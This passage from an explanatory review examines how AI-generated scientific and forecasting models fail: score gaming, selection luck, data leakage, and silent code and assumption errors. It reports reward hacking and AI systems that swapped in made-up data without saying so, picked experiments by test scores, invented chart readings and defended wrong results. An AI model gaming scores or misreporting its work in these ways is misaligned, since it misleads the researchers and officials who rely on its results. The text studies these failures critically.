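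The team promised a subsection on designing metrics, which the referee welcomed in the second round of review, but the discussion in the revised paper's main text does not include it. Readers who want to apply ERA to a new field therefore get less guidance on designing metrics than on the search formula, even though the formula is the part they could most easily leave unchanged.

The score also limits what the finished program can do. For GIFT-Eval, the team scored programs only on the error of a single best guess, which was the benchmark's main ranking measure at the time. When a referee asked for a score that also judged uncertainty, the team replied that this would require a new search that would take a lot of computation, because the program they had found produced only single-number forecasts. They added that the two kinds of score ranked the leaderboard's models almost identically.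 This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know how far off a forecast might be.

### The single-cell benchmark

Scientists can disagree about a score even when a whole field uses it. The cell biology benchmark OpenProblems applies 13 metrics to each of six datasets. Some measure how well a method removes differences between batches of data, and others measure how well it preserves real biological differences. The overall score is the average of all 78 results, and any metric that a program fails to compute counts as zero.

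A referee who focused on this task raised two objections to the benchmark in the *Peer Review File*. The first was that the cell-type labels were not a clear ground truth, because they came from groups that other computer models had found in the data. The second was that a program could score well partly by agreeing with those models.

The other objection was that the benchmark might reward programs for removing real biological differences. If two laboratories measure the same blood sample on different machines, any difference between the results is an artefact and should be removed. But if the batches come from different patients, some of the differences are real, such as one patient's immune cells being more active than another's. A program that makes the two patients look alike gets credit for removing a batch effect, and metrics that only check cell types can't detect the loss.

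The paper's methods section gives this objection some support. Aygün and colleagues looked for a search dataset with at least seven donors and counted each donor as a batch, so their searches favoured programs that reduced differences between people. Because they used only healthy donors, losing those differences is probably less serious than it would be in a study comparing sick patients with healthy ones.

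The referee acknowledged that these were problems with the benchmark in general, and that ERA had improved its score on the metric, as the team had asked. The published file contains no reply from the team. ERA's 14% gain over the best published method on the benchmark is real, but biologists who care about differences between patients would need another test before using the program.

Even a forecasting expert would find this problem hard to spot without a background in cell biology. The code does what it should, the test data are separate from the search data, and the score is the one the field uses.

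### Score gaming

Score gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score without doing the intended task better. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores well. Unlike a lucky result on the validation data, score gaming can keep producing high scores on new data.

A program can score well by exploiting gaps in hospital reporting. Suppose the hospitals in one state stop reporting for several weeks every summer, and the data table shows zeros for those weeks. A program that learns this pattern can forecast zero admissions with a very narrow interval and get an almost perfect WIS. It will do just as well on test data with the same gaps, even though it is predicting when hospitals will report rather than how many patients they will admit. The zeros in ERA's COVID-19 data make this shortcut possible, but they don't by themselves show that any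 program used it.

Another referee warned about reward hacking in general. The team agreed that AI systems can "cheat" and described two defences in the *Peer Review File*. They read the code, which took far less time than inventing the methods would have, and they kept the final test data separate from the search. Reading the code can reveal a program that copies answers or exploits missing reports, provided the reader knows what the zeros mean. Separate test data protect against programs that have merely adapted to the validation data. Neither defence helps much if the score rewards the wrong thing, as it may in the cell biology benchmark.

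Martinson and colleagues built their two defences, the log scale and the automated judge, into the search. The log scale probably worked because US states differ so much in size. On the ordinary scale, a 10% error in a state with 1,000 admissions counts as much as forecasting double the true number in ten states with 10 admissions each. A program can therefore improve its score by refining its forecasts for the largest states while those for small states remain badly wrong. On a log scale, each of the ten doubled forecasts counts about seven times as much as the 10% error in the large state, so a program no longer benefits from neglecting small states.

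No scale can prevent every kind of gaming. Log scores usually add 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm. A forecast of 5 for a state that reports 0 then gets the same penalty as a forecast of 599 for a state that reports 99. The missing-report shortcut would therefore improve scores more than before, so someone would still have to deal with the zeros.

The automated judge checks whether a program follows the theory it was given, which the WIS can't measure. A check of this kind might have caught the program that used ComBat in place of LIGER. But people still have to choose the theory and describe it correctly, and a search can game the judge's verdict as well as the score. For example, a program might contain all the equations of an infection model but barely use them in its forecasts. Domain experts would have to read a sample of the approved programs to find out how often the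 judge is wrong.

### Questions without outcomes

ERA needs a score for every program, but for many important questions no score is available. Some forecasts reach decades ahead, and others concern an event that will happen once or not at all. Language models can still write programs for these questions. *Introducing Squiggle AI*, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), presents a tool that writes them in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertainty. Users type in what they want to estimate and don't need to know the language. QURI suggests using the tool for early cost-effectiveness models.

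Suppose a health department wants to know how many lives a stockpile of ventilators would save over the next ten years. A program might use a range of 5% to 30% for the chance of a severe pandemic in that time, and 1,000 to 10,000 for the number of lives the stockpile would save in such a pandemic. It then draws a value from each range, multiplies the two and repeats this thousands of times. The lowest pair of values gives an expected 50 lives saved and the highest gives 3,000. The program is short and a careful reader can follow every step, but running it doesn't help to show whether the ranges are sensible.

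Waiting ten years would not help much in judging which pandemic forecast was better. If no pandemic came, a 5% forecast would score better than a 30% forecast, but that would be very weak evidence for 5%, because even if 30% were exactly right, there would be a 70% chance of a decade without a pandemic. A team making weekly flu forecasts, by contrast, collects thousands of outcomes in one season.

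For this kind of question, it is probably safer to generate a few programs with different structures and look at where they disagree than to invent a substitute score, such as a language model's rating of how plausible each program looks. A search using such a score could rank hundreds of candidates, but it would select for plausibility, and the top-ranked program might be the one whose weakest assumption is hardest to spot.

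People can also test some of the parts against data. Historical records give a rough check on how often pandemics occur, and hospital data from COVID-19 can show how many ventilated patients survived. Someone who knows the subject has to judge the remaining assumptions. In the stockpile example, an intensive-care doctor might point out that ventilators are useless without trained staff, and that the program doesn't account for staff.

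QURI expects Squiggle AI's results to be "fairly understandable" and describes the tool partly as an experiment in how well language models reason. People can argue about an estimate more easily if they understand it, which is valuable when there is no score to settle the argument. But understanding an estimate doesn't give a non-specialist the knowledge to notice that it leaves out the staff.

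## Why the best-scoring model may not forecast best

Even with a sensible task and a good scoring rule, the best-scoring model in a search may be an ordinary one that was lucky in the validation weeks. Its score can also depend on information that no forecaster had at the time, or on conditions that have since changed.

### Luck in the winning score

If 1,000 candidate models all forecast equally well, their validation scores will still differ by luck. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be 3.24 standard deviations better than the model's true performance. With a standard deviation of 2% of the score, the winner looks about 6.5% better than it is. This overestimate shrinks slowly as the number of candidates falls. It is still about 5.0% with 100 candidates and about 3.1% with ten.

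Luck gives the winner less of an advantage in a real search because the candidates are related. ERA's programs, for example, descend from one another and share the same validation weeks. If those weeks were unusually easy to forecast, all the scores would improve together and the ranking would stay much the same. Only luck that differs between candidates can change which one wins. If the candidates share 90% of the variance in their errors, the standard deviation of the remaining luck is 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%, and the winner's expected advantage from luck falls to about 2%.

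Real candidates also differ in skill. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 2%, and luck adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The best of 1,000 will then look about 9.2% better than the average candidate, and about half of that lead will reflect skill. Picking the top candidate is still sensible, but its validation score is a poor estimate of how well it will forecast.

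In the first example, the winner's expected advantage on untouched test data is zero, as long as nobody uses that data to choose a model. If a team tests ten equally good finalists and reports the best test score, the expected advantage is again 3.1%, assuming the test scores are as noisy as the validation scores.

### When searches overfit

A search overfits when it adapts to accidents in the validation data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an extreme case. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, searched for a way to estimate AI models' performance on 107 computer-use tasks from their results on 32 of them. The software validated each method on six models, fitting it to five and testing it on the one left out, until each model had been left out once. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which played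 no part in the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model can't give a precise estimate of the error, but if the improvement had been real, at least some of it should have shown up there.

Other searches have overfitted surprisingly little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based research agents eight machine-learning tasks, including census predictions, image recognition and language modelling. One agent tried many approaches and saw their validation scores. Another summarised the winning approach in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data achieved largely the same performance. A summary that short has room for a few standard choices but not for the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the gain probably came from those choices.

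The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score above all else. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent reached a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary.

Their tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples each, which helps to explain the difference from the search with six models. For a measure such as the percentage of correct answers, they limit the gap between the validation score and the true score to

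ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of independent validation examples, N is the number of feedback histories that could have led to the chosen model, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. In their example, an agent submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. With 5,000 examples, the limit is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points by the seventh improvement. With 100 examples, the second figure would be about 33 points.

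Epidemic forecasting is closer to the smaller number. ERA's six validation weeks contained 1,248 forecasts (6 weeks × 52 places × 4 horizons), but these are far from independent, as are those in its April test. The formula doesn't apply directly to the WIS, which isn't a percentage, but it suggests that reassuring results from large image collections are weak evidence about a search that uses six weeks of hospital data.

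Inconsistent scoring can do as much damage as too little data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's research agent on 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agents divided the data and reported their own scores, their average leaderboard position was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and slightly lower after 72 hours. When separate software scored every program on the same hidden data, and the final choice was based on a second hidden set, the average was the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

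Choosing the final program on the unused set instead of the data that had guided the search made little difference, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noisy scoring more than overfitting for the earlier failures. This fits the arithmetic above, because chance affects candidates' scores more similarly when they are all scored on the same data than when each has its own division of the data. Some of the agents' scoring code also had bugs that produced perfect scores whatever the data, which more searching could not fix.

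### FluZoo: a search misled by quick calibration

Even with a consistent score, a search can go wrong if it takes a shortcut when fitting the candidates. This happened in FluZoo, an influenza experiment that *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) used to stress-test a new way of fitting generated models. A language model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote several kinds of epidemic programs, many of them variations on the susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered (SEIR) model. An outer search changed the programs' structure, for example by linking infections across regions. An inner calibration fitted each program's numbers, such as its contact rate, to past seasons.

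The programs forecast the share of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, for the whole US and ten regions. Sheneman fitted them on seasons from 2010 to 2017, validated them on three later seasons and tested them on the 2023–24 season. Automatic checks rejected programs that didn't compile, gave infinite results, became unstable with random settings or couldn't produce a forecast.

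Full calibration takes time, so the search gave each program only 60 rounds of adjustment. The best program from three separate 200-step searches had 11 adjustable numbers and a validation error of 0.0100, or about one percentage point of outpatient visits. It appeared to beat a hand-written regional SEIR model. Sheneman then gave the models 300 rounds of adjustment and tested them more strictly, starting forecasts from several dates and re-estimating the initial conditions each time. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures typical forecast error and gives large misses extra weight.

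| Model after full calibration | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best generated program | 0.01477 | 0.01812 |
| Hand-written regional SEIR | 0.01488 | 0.01805 |
| SEIR with fading immunity | 0.01473 | 0.01856 |

The generated program lost its advantage on the test season, when it and the hand-written SEIR model differed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point of visits.

Sheneman attributes the more flexible program's original lead to its short calibration. In only 60 rounds, its 11 numbers could not change enough to fit chance patterns in the training seasons, so it scored better on the validation seasons than it did after full calibration. The outer search then favoured programs that benefited from stopping early. This explanation is plausible, but the second test changed the forecast dates and initial conditions as well as the number of rounds, so the comparison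 can't show how much each change contributed. Some of the original lead may also have been selection luck. Testing the lightly calibrated program on the 2023–24 season would help separate these explanations. If it did well, stopping early might be a useful method in its own right.

Sheneman's simplest remedy is to calibrate the leading candidates fully and rank them again. In a search of 600 programs with 60 rounds each, recalibrating the top 20 from scratch for 300 rounds would add only a sixth to the computation. A good program that calibrates slowly could still miss the top 20. Sheneman also suggests choosing programs by their forecasts from many starting dates, penalising complicated programs, and preferring structures that several independent searches find. Because there are so few test seasons, Sheneman recommends checking whether a difference between programs is larger than chance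 would produce.

The same approach worked better on simulated battery data, where Sheneman knew the formula that generated the measurements. Two of the three searches found a formula of the right form, and the result held up after full calibration. The battery data contained a sharp bend that only some structures could reproduce. Flu seasons seem to give a much weaker signal about which structure is right, so a search is more likely to select a model that scored well by chance.

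### Data leakage

A model can score well because information about the future has leaked into its test data, and testing on those data won't reveal the problem. Suppose a program divides each week's flu admissions by the highest weekly figure of the season, a common way to put large and small hospitals on the same scale. If a hospital has 165 admissions this week and later peaks at 500, the program receives the value 0.33, from which it can infer that admissions will roughly triple before they fall. On the real forecast date, nobody knows the peak. The code looks tidy, and splitting the data strictly by date after this scaling doesn't remove the leak.

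Information about the test period can also leak in through a language model's training. If the model has read about last winter's wave, it may write a program that suits last winter, even if the program itself uses only earlier data. Large forecasting models trained on many data series have a similar problem. Aygün and colleagues note that GIFT-Eval, the general forecasting benchmark they used, changed one of its categories in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into the training data of such models. ERA's program didn't use that training data.

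Revised data are an especially easy leak to miss because every date in the table can be correct. Suppose the hospital reports 165 admissions for one week, admits 195 patients the next week, and later corrects the first figure to 180. A model that forecasts by repeating the latest figure would miss by 30 in real time, but by only 15 in a retrospective test that uses the corrected data.

The leak can also change which program scores best. First reports are often incomplete, so a sensible real-time program may give the latest week less weight. This is a disadvantage on corrected data, so a search will tend to favour programs that give the latest week full weight.

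Bracher and Funk used forecasts shared by the ERA team to trace ERA's lead over the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble to revisions in admissions data. They grouped 1,430 state-week combinations by how much the latest available admissions figure later changed. A relative WIS of 1.00 means ERA and the ensemble did equally well, and 0.69 means ERA did 31% better.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's relative WIS |
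|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The nine state-weeks with the largest absolute revisions accounted for 20% of the total difference. In those nine, ERA's average WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference, with scores of 49 for ERA and 73 for the ensemble.

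The table doesn't explain why ERA still had an 8% advantage where the latest figure changed by only 1% to 5%. This may be partly because a small percentage can mean many patients. In a state with 1,000 admissions, a 5% revision is 50 patients, while the ensemble's average WIS was 29. When Bracher and Funk grouped the revisions by number of patients instead, ERA's combined advantage was only 2% for revisions of up to ten patients, although this group probably contains many small states.

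They conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The evidence is strong, but it comes from sorting existing forecasts. Rerunning the ERA searches with only the data available on each forecast date would measure the effect directly and show whether the leak had changed which programs the search chose.

Aygün and colleagues disclosed in their methods section that they used later data, but Bracher and Funk think the team underestimated how much this mattered. Bracher and Funk recommend testing prospectively or, when a test has to be retrospective, using stored copies of the data from each forecast date. Their finding doesn't conflict with Google's good results in the prospective 2025–26 season, for which the team substantially revised its method.

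The same leak matters less when every model in a comparison benefits from it. FluZoo also used the latest versions of its flu figures, but it did so for both its AI-generated and its hand-written models, so the tie between them is still informative.

### Failures inside automated research systems

Some AI systems choose the datasets, run the experiments and write the paper themselves. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of failure. It used an invented task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a program had to learn to tell whether the sequence obeyed a hidden rule, such as having an even number of squares.

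To test how AI systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 to pick four of 20 randomly named datasets of increasing difficulty. The systems could see the best previous score on each dataset, and a higher score indicated an easier dataset. In 82% of the 945 Agent Laboratory runs that made a choice, the system took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. Easy datasets made up 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers hid the previous scores, that share fell to 18%.

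To test for data leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong answer. A program that hadn't seen the test answers should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. Agent Laboratory slightly exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, and The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, three of them with a perfect score. The logs and code showed that the systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and had not trained on the test answers. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement.

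Luo and colleagues tested for metric misuse with two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They could lower the score on either measure by adding wrong answers to one kind of sequence. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss. The researchers found no sign that the systems deliberately picked flattering measures, but the order of a list is still a bad basis for choosing how to measure success.

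The fourth failure, selection after the fact, is the selection problem described at the start of this section, except that the test data also influence the choice. Both systems use a language model to choose which experiment to develop or report, and that model can see the test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same experiment was best on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A model that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal as before.

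Agent Laboratory went from choosing the original best experiment in 78.5% of 200 trials to choosing it in 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 went from 82% to 31.5%, and it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from none. Once a system uses test scores to choose an experiment, the test score in its paper becomes another validation score. Someone without forecasting or statistical training may see "test accuracy" and assume that the test data played no part in the choice.

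A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing these failures. Luo and colleagues asked a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each failure in 200 projects. Half of the projects contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Failure | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
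| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Logs and code are worth keeping because they help reviewers find flaws, but the language model still raised many false alarms when it had them. With this extra material, it caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If ten projects in a hundred were flawed, it would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound ones. The researchers inserted some of the leaks and metric problems by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The experiment didn't test how well human experts would do with the same material.

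No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, and two systems running on 2025 language models are a small sample. Newer language models may follow instructions about datasets and measures more reliably. Choosing a model by its test results has more to do with how the systems were built, and developers could prevent it by hiding those results until the choice is final.

### Google Flu Trends

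Automatic selection misled flu forecasters long before language models could write code. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current flu activity from Google searches. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how software compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures on influenza-like illness and kept the 45 that together matched them best. When tested on data from the 2007–08 season that had not been used in the selection, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

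*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains why Google Flu Trends' close fit to past data was less reassuring than it looked. The developers searched 50 million terms for ones that fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match the flu season by chance or because they followed the same calendar. The developers removed such terms by hand, including searches about high-school basketball, which also rise in winter. The model missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Its estimates were also too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and a simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate.

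The held-out season had been a proper test, but it was another ordinary winter, so a search term that merely followed the calendar could pass as easily as one people typed because they were ill. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could change what people typed without any change in their health.

### New variants and policies

A test score is evidence about new weeks that resemble the test weeks. The formula from Bertran and colleagues assumes that the validation examples and future cases come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, adding more examples from before the change cannot correct for the difference.

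Suppose a COVID-19 model has learned that 2% of people with a recorded infection enter hospital two weeks later. After a week with 10,000 recorded infections, it forecasts 200 admissions. If a new variant is half as likely to cause severe illness, only 100 people will be admitted. Suppose instead that the virus stays the same but the government closes its free testing sites, and recorded infections fall by half while people keep getting ill at the same rate. The model then forecasts 100 admissions from 5,000 recorded infections, but 200 people are admitted. In both cases, the forecast is wrong even though the code runs correctly and the earlier test score was measured correctly.

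Automated search can help a model catch up by choosing a new program every week, as in ERA's season-long test. But one week after a sudden change, five of that test's six validation weeks would still reflect the old conditions, and nobody could yet score a three-week forecast made since the change. A program that has adapted to the new conditions may therefore score worse than one that hasn't. A domain expert who hears that the testing sites are closing can warn officials before the first bad score.

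## Wrong assumptions and code errors in programs that run

A generated model can also be wrong from the start because the program represents something other than what its user intended. A computer stops at an instruction it can't carry out, but it can run a simulation of the wrong epidemic without an error. Tests help only if someone knows which answers to expect. A model of a different disease would pass a typical test of an epidemic program, which checks that the program finishes, that no count is negative and that the population stays the same size.

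Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens in engineering. They gave language models 220 descriptions of physical problems and asked for input files for MOOSE, a widely used simulation framework. Software then worked out which equations each file contained and compared them with those in an expert's reference file. When the three main models could use error messages to repair their files, 74% to 83% of the files ran. But 39% to 40% of all files ran without meeting the study's threshold for matching the request, so about half of the running simulations had the wrong equations, boundary conditions or other settings.

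The share of files that ran but were wrong fell to between 28% and 31% when, instead of error messages, the language models received a list of places where a file departed from the equations they had drawn up for the task. Song and colleagues note that a language model may explain the physics correctly and still leave part of it out of the code. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

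### Five kinds of silent error

| Error | Example in a flu model |
|---|---|
| Misread variable or unit | The program treats weekly admissions as daily admissions |
| Invented or dropped data | A curve copied from a published chart lacks three of its points |
| Wrong equation | People recover before they have had a chance to infect anyone |
| Copied mistake | A paper forgets that immunity fades, and so does the program |
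| Unsuitable statistical assumption | The forecast assumes that admissions vary much less than they do |

A script can look normal despite a large unit error. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) describes scripts that language models wrote for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The scripts often gave a projectile a speed of 2000, apparently in metres per second, but the required unit was ångströms per picosecond. One ångström per picosecond is 100 metres per second, so the projectile would move 100 times too fast.

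### A recovery time entered as a daily rate

Suppose people with flu are infectious for five days on average. In a simple mechanistic model, γ × I people recover each day, where I is the number of infectious people and γ is the recovery rate. The correct rate is 1/5, or 0.2 per day. If a language model reads "recovery: 5 days" in a paper and writes γ = 5, the average simulated infection lasts a fifth of a day, or 4.8 hours.

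With a contact rate of β = 0.3, the modelled epidemic would die out at once and somebody would probably notice. But modellers often set β by calibrating the model to data. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − γ. If the data show growth of 0.1 per day, or doubling about once a week, calibration gives β = 0.3 in the correct program and β = 5.1 in the wrong one, so both curves rise at the same speed.

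The number of people whom each infectious person infects at the start is R₀ = β/γ. The share of the population infected by the end, z, follows from

z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

| | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate γ | 0.2 per day | 5 per day |
| Fitted contact rate β | 0.3 per day | 5.1 per day |
| R₀ | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Share of population infected | 58% | 3.9% |
| Daily decline near the end | 7% | 9% |

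The wrong program produces only a fifteenth as many infections, but it can still fit the hospital admissions data. Admissions also depend on the share of infections that lead to one. If that share is also estimated during calibration, the estimate can be 15% instead of 1%, and both programs will produce about 5,800 admissions per million people. The curves rise together and fall at similar speeds, so the wrong one can look plausible next to noisy data.

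An epidemiologist who saw the fitted values would object to a flu infection that lasts less than five hours, or to a flu season that puts 15% of infected people in hospital. Someone who knows forecasting but not flu might accept both. If the modeller had used other evidence to fix the hospital share at 1%, the mistake would have been visible even without an epidemiologist, because no value of β could have matched both the early growth and the total admissions.

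### The TMAP8 study

Calibration also played a part in a test of coding agents on TMAP8, a simulation code built on MOOSE. TMAP8 models how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion plants would use as fuel, moves through materials. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used agents to build two new validation cases, which compare TMAP8's results with published laboratory measurements.

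One case concerned a lithium ceramic in which neutron damage creates defects that trap tritium. Heating the ceramic repairs the defects and releases the tritium. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to translate a published model of this process into the simulation code TMAP8. The agent left out the term for tritium released as defects disappear, because the paper describing the model had left it out too. The simulation therefore kept too much tritium trapped and didn't respond properly to the repair of defects. The team found the error through extensive testing and adversarial human review, in which people actively look for faults. Automated checks alone had not revealed it.

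To notice the omission, a reviewer would have had to know what heat does to damaged ceramics, because the program matched the paper line by line. Calibration can also make the omission harder to see. Here it reduced the model's error against the measurements from 23.1% to 9.2%, and adjustments of that size could partly make up for a missing term, just as a higher β made up for the wrong recovery rate.

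The other case concerned the release of deuterium, another form of hydrogen, from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. No published model existed, so an agent running on GPT-5.4 had to propose one. Its first model treated the oxide and the tungsten as separate regions, which was more complicated than necessary, and the agent then helped the developer switch to a simpler version. The final model reproduced the main trends, but some of its peaks had the wrong height or shape.

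For this case, the developer also asked the agent to read the measurements off a published chart. The agent captured some of the trends but ignored some data points and made up others, without indicating any uncertainty, and the team had to read the chart by hand. Invented measurements are especially harmful in a validation case because the simulation is judged against them, so a correct model would look worse for not matching them.

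*AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to reduce this risk in nuclear reactor modelling. The agent writes the values it extracts from engineering documents into a readable file, so that an expert can correct them before it generates any simulation code. It also labels the values it had to assume. The agent recovered about 88% of the information it needed from PDF text, so the expert still has to look for gaps.

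Bhave and colleagues report that a developer with little knowledge of the physical model finished a case in about six hours, while an experienced contributor had needed four to five days for a comparable one, though they warn that this was not a controlled comparison. They also found that faster production left people with more to review. Two cases are too few to show how often agents make such errors, and the team could report only the ones it found.

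### What EpidemIQs caught and missed

Other agents can do some of the checking. EpidemIQs, the system Samaei and colleagues built to run epidemic modelling studies, divides the work into background research, modelling, simulation, analysis and writing. In each phase, "scientist" agents plan the work and review the results, and they can pass narrow tasks such as calculations or literature searches to "expert" agents.

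The team ran EpidemIQs 20 times on each of five questions about how infections spread through networks of contacts. All 100 runs produced a complete paper, but human experts judged an average of only 79% successful, meaning that the conclusion was correct and the simulations supported it. A single agent with the same tools and equivalent instructions succeeded in 22% or 26% of runs, depending on the language model, so dividing the work among agents clearly helped.

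In one run, the average number of recovered people was below one, and the agent analysing the data misread this count as a fraction of the population. Another agent noticed the inconsistency and consulted a third, which examined the plots and gave the correct interpretation.

A more serious error went uncaught when an agent wrote its own simulation program for a network whose contacts changed over time. The program updated people's states in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered too early and the outbreak came out too small. The agent that analysed the results noticed a large gap between the simulation and the theory but attributed it to the changing contacts.

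Another error resembles the recovery example. People in the network became active at a rate of 3 per time step, so the chance of becoming active at least once in a step was 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. The agent instead multiplied the rate by the time, a shortcut that works only when the result is much smaller than 1. Here it gave a probability of 3, so the program made everyone active in every step. Because the code was syntactically correct, the error went unnoticed through the simulation and analysis phases.

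Samaei and colleagues attribute about 60% of the failures to faulty logic or methods and about 30% to convenient but incorrect assumptions. Asking an agent to reconsider such an error may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, describes an agent that produced sophisticated, consistent but wrong arguments for an incorrect result. When prompted further, the agent gave more elaborate justifications and did not correct the physics.

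A polished paper can mislead an automated reviewer too. When a language model scored the single agent's papers, its averages for the five questions ranged from 7.3 to 8.6 out of ten, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 from human experts. The language model was given only the manuscripts, whereas the experts could also inspect the code and results.

### Unsuitable statistical assumptions

Some errors are invisible even to a careful reader of the code. Suppose a program forecasts 100 admissions with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. Its standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here 10, so the 95% interval runs from about 80 to 120. If infections come in clusters and the real standard deviation is 30, about half of the outcomes will fall outside that interval. The code implements the method correctly, so a reviewer can discover that the method is unsuitable only by checking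 the data.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in probabilistic programs, which describe how chance could have produced the data and let software estimate the unknown quantities. They planted 14 types of error and created 200 test cases, all with programs that ran. Basic tests inevitably caught none of the errors, because they only checked that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. More demanding tests might have done better.

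Statistical checks caught 88% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct programs. One check generates artificial data from the fitted model and compares features such as the spread, the maximum and the number of zeros with those of the real data. For the Poisson example, the artificial weeks would vary far less than the real ones. Another check compares how well the program and a known correct program predict held-out data. Forecasters don't normally have a correct program to compare with, and without one the checks caught between 62% and 78% of the errors. A check that used only data simulated from the model itself caught 5%, because a model that doesn't match the real data can still match data it generated.

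Language models also make these errors when researchers don't plant them. Xu and colleagues asked nine language models to write programs from neutral descriptions of modelling tasks. Among the programs that ran, the share with unsuitable assumptions ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The team then gave the language models different kinds of feedback and asked them to repair their programs. The table covers 98 faulty programs from the seven more capable language models.

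| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for statistical modelling | 63% |
| None, apart from a warning that the program might be wrong | 46% |
| Summary of the data and news that the tests had passed | 46% |
| News that the tests had passed | 36% |

Feedback that tests had passed led to fewer repairs than no feedback, so a weak test can do harm. The 84% result is encouraging, but it comes from fairly simple models whose correct form Xu and colleagues already knew.

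### Why interventions raise the stakes

People often use mechanistic models to predict the effect of an intervention, such as vaccinating part of the population. The test data usually come from situations without that intervention, so a good forecasting score is little evidence that the model predicts its effect correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks have the same limit, because no test of predictions can distinguish two programs that assume different causes but make identical predictions.

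The two flu programs with different recovery rates lead to very different advice. If a vaccine blocks infection completely, the share of people who need it to prevent an epidemic is 1 − 1/R₀, which is 33% in the correct program and 2% in the wrong one. A 10% cut in contacts would reduce the share of people infected from 58% to 47% in the correct program, but would prevent the epidemic in the wrong one. A health department could follow the wrong program's advice because its forecasts had been accurate for a winter.

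*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested how well AI agents deal with this difference between prediction and mechanism. Each agent had to measure the thermal properties of a simulated material using a second simulator, which sometimes lacked part of the real physics. In one example, the sample contained a glued joint that the second simulator didn't include. The best fit looked almost perfect, but its estimate of how easily heat flowed through the material was 12% too low.

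When physics was missing, the agents' 95% ranges for the material's properties contained the true values only 20% to 62% of the time for seven of the nine language models. GPT-6 Astra reached 94% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99%. Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true properties only 62% of the time, yet a new measurement fell within its predicted range in every one of these runs.

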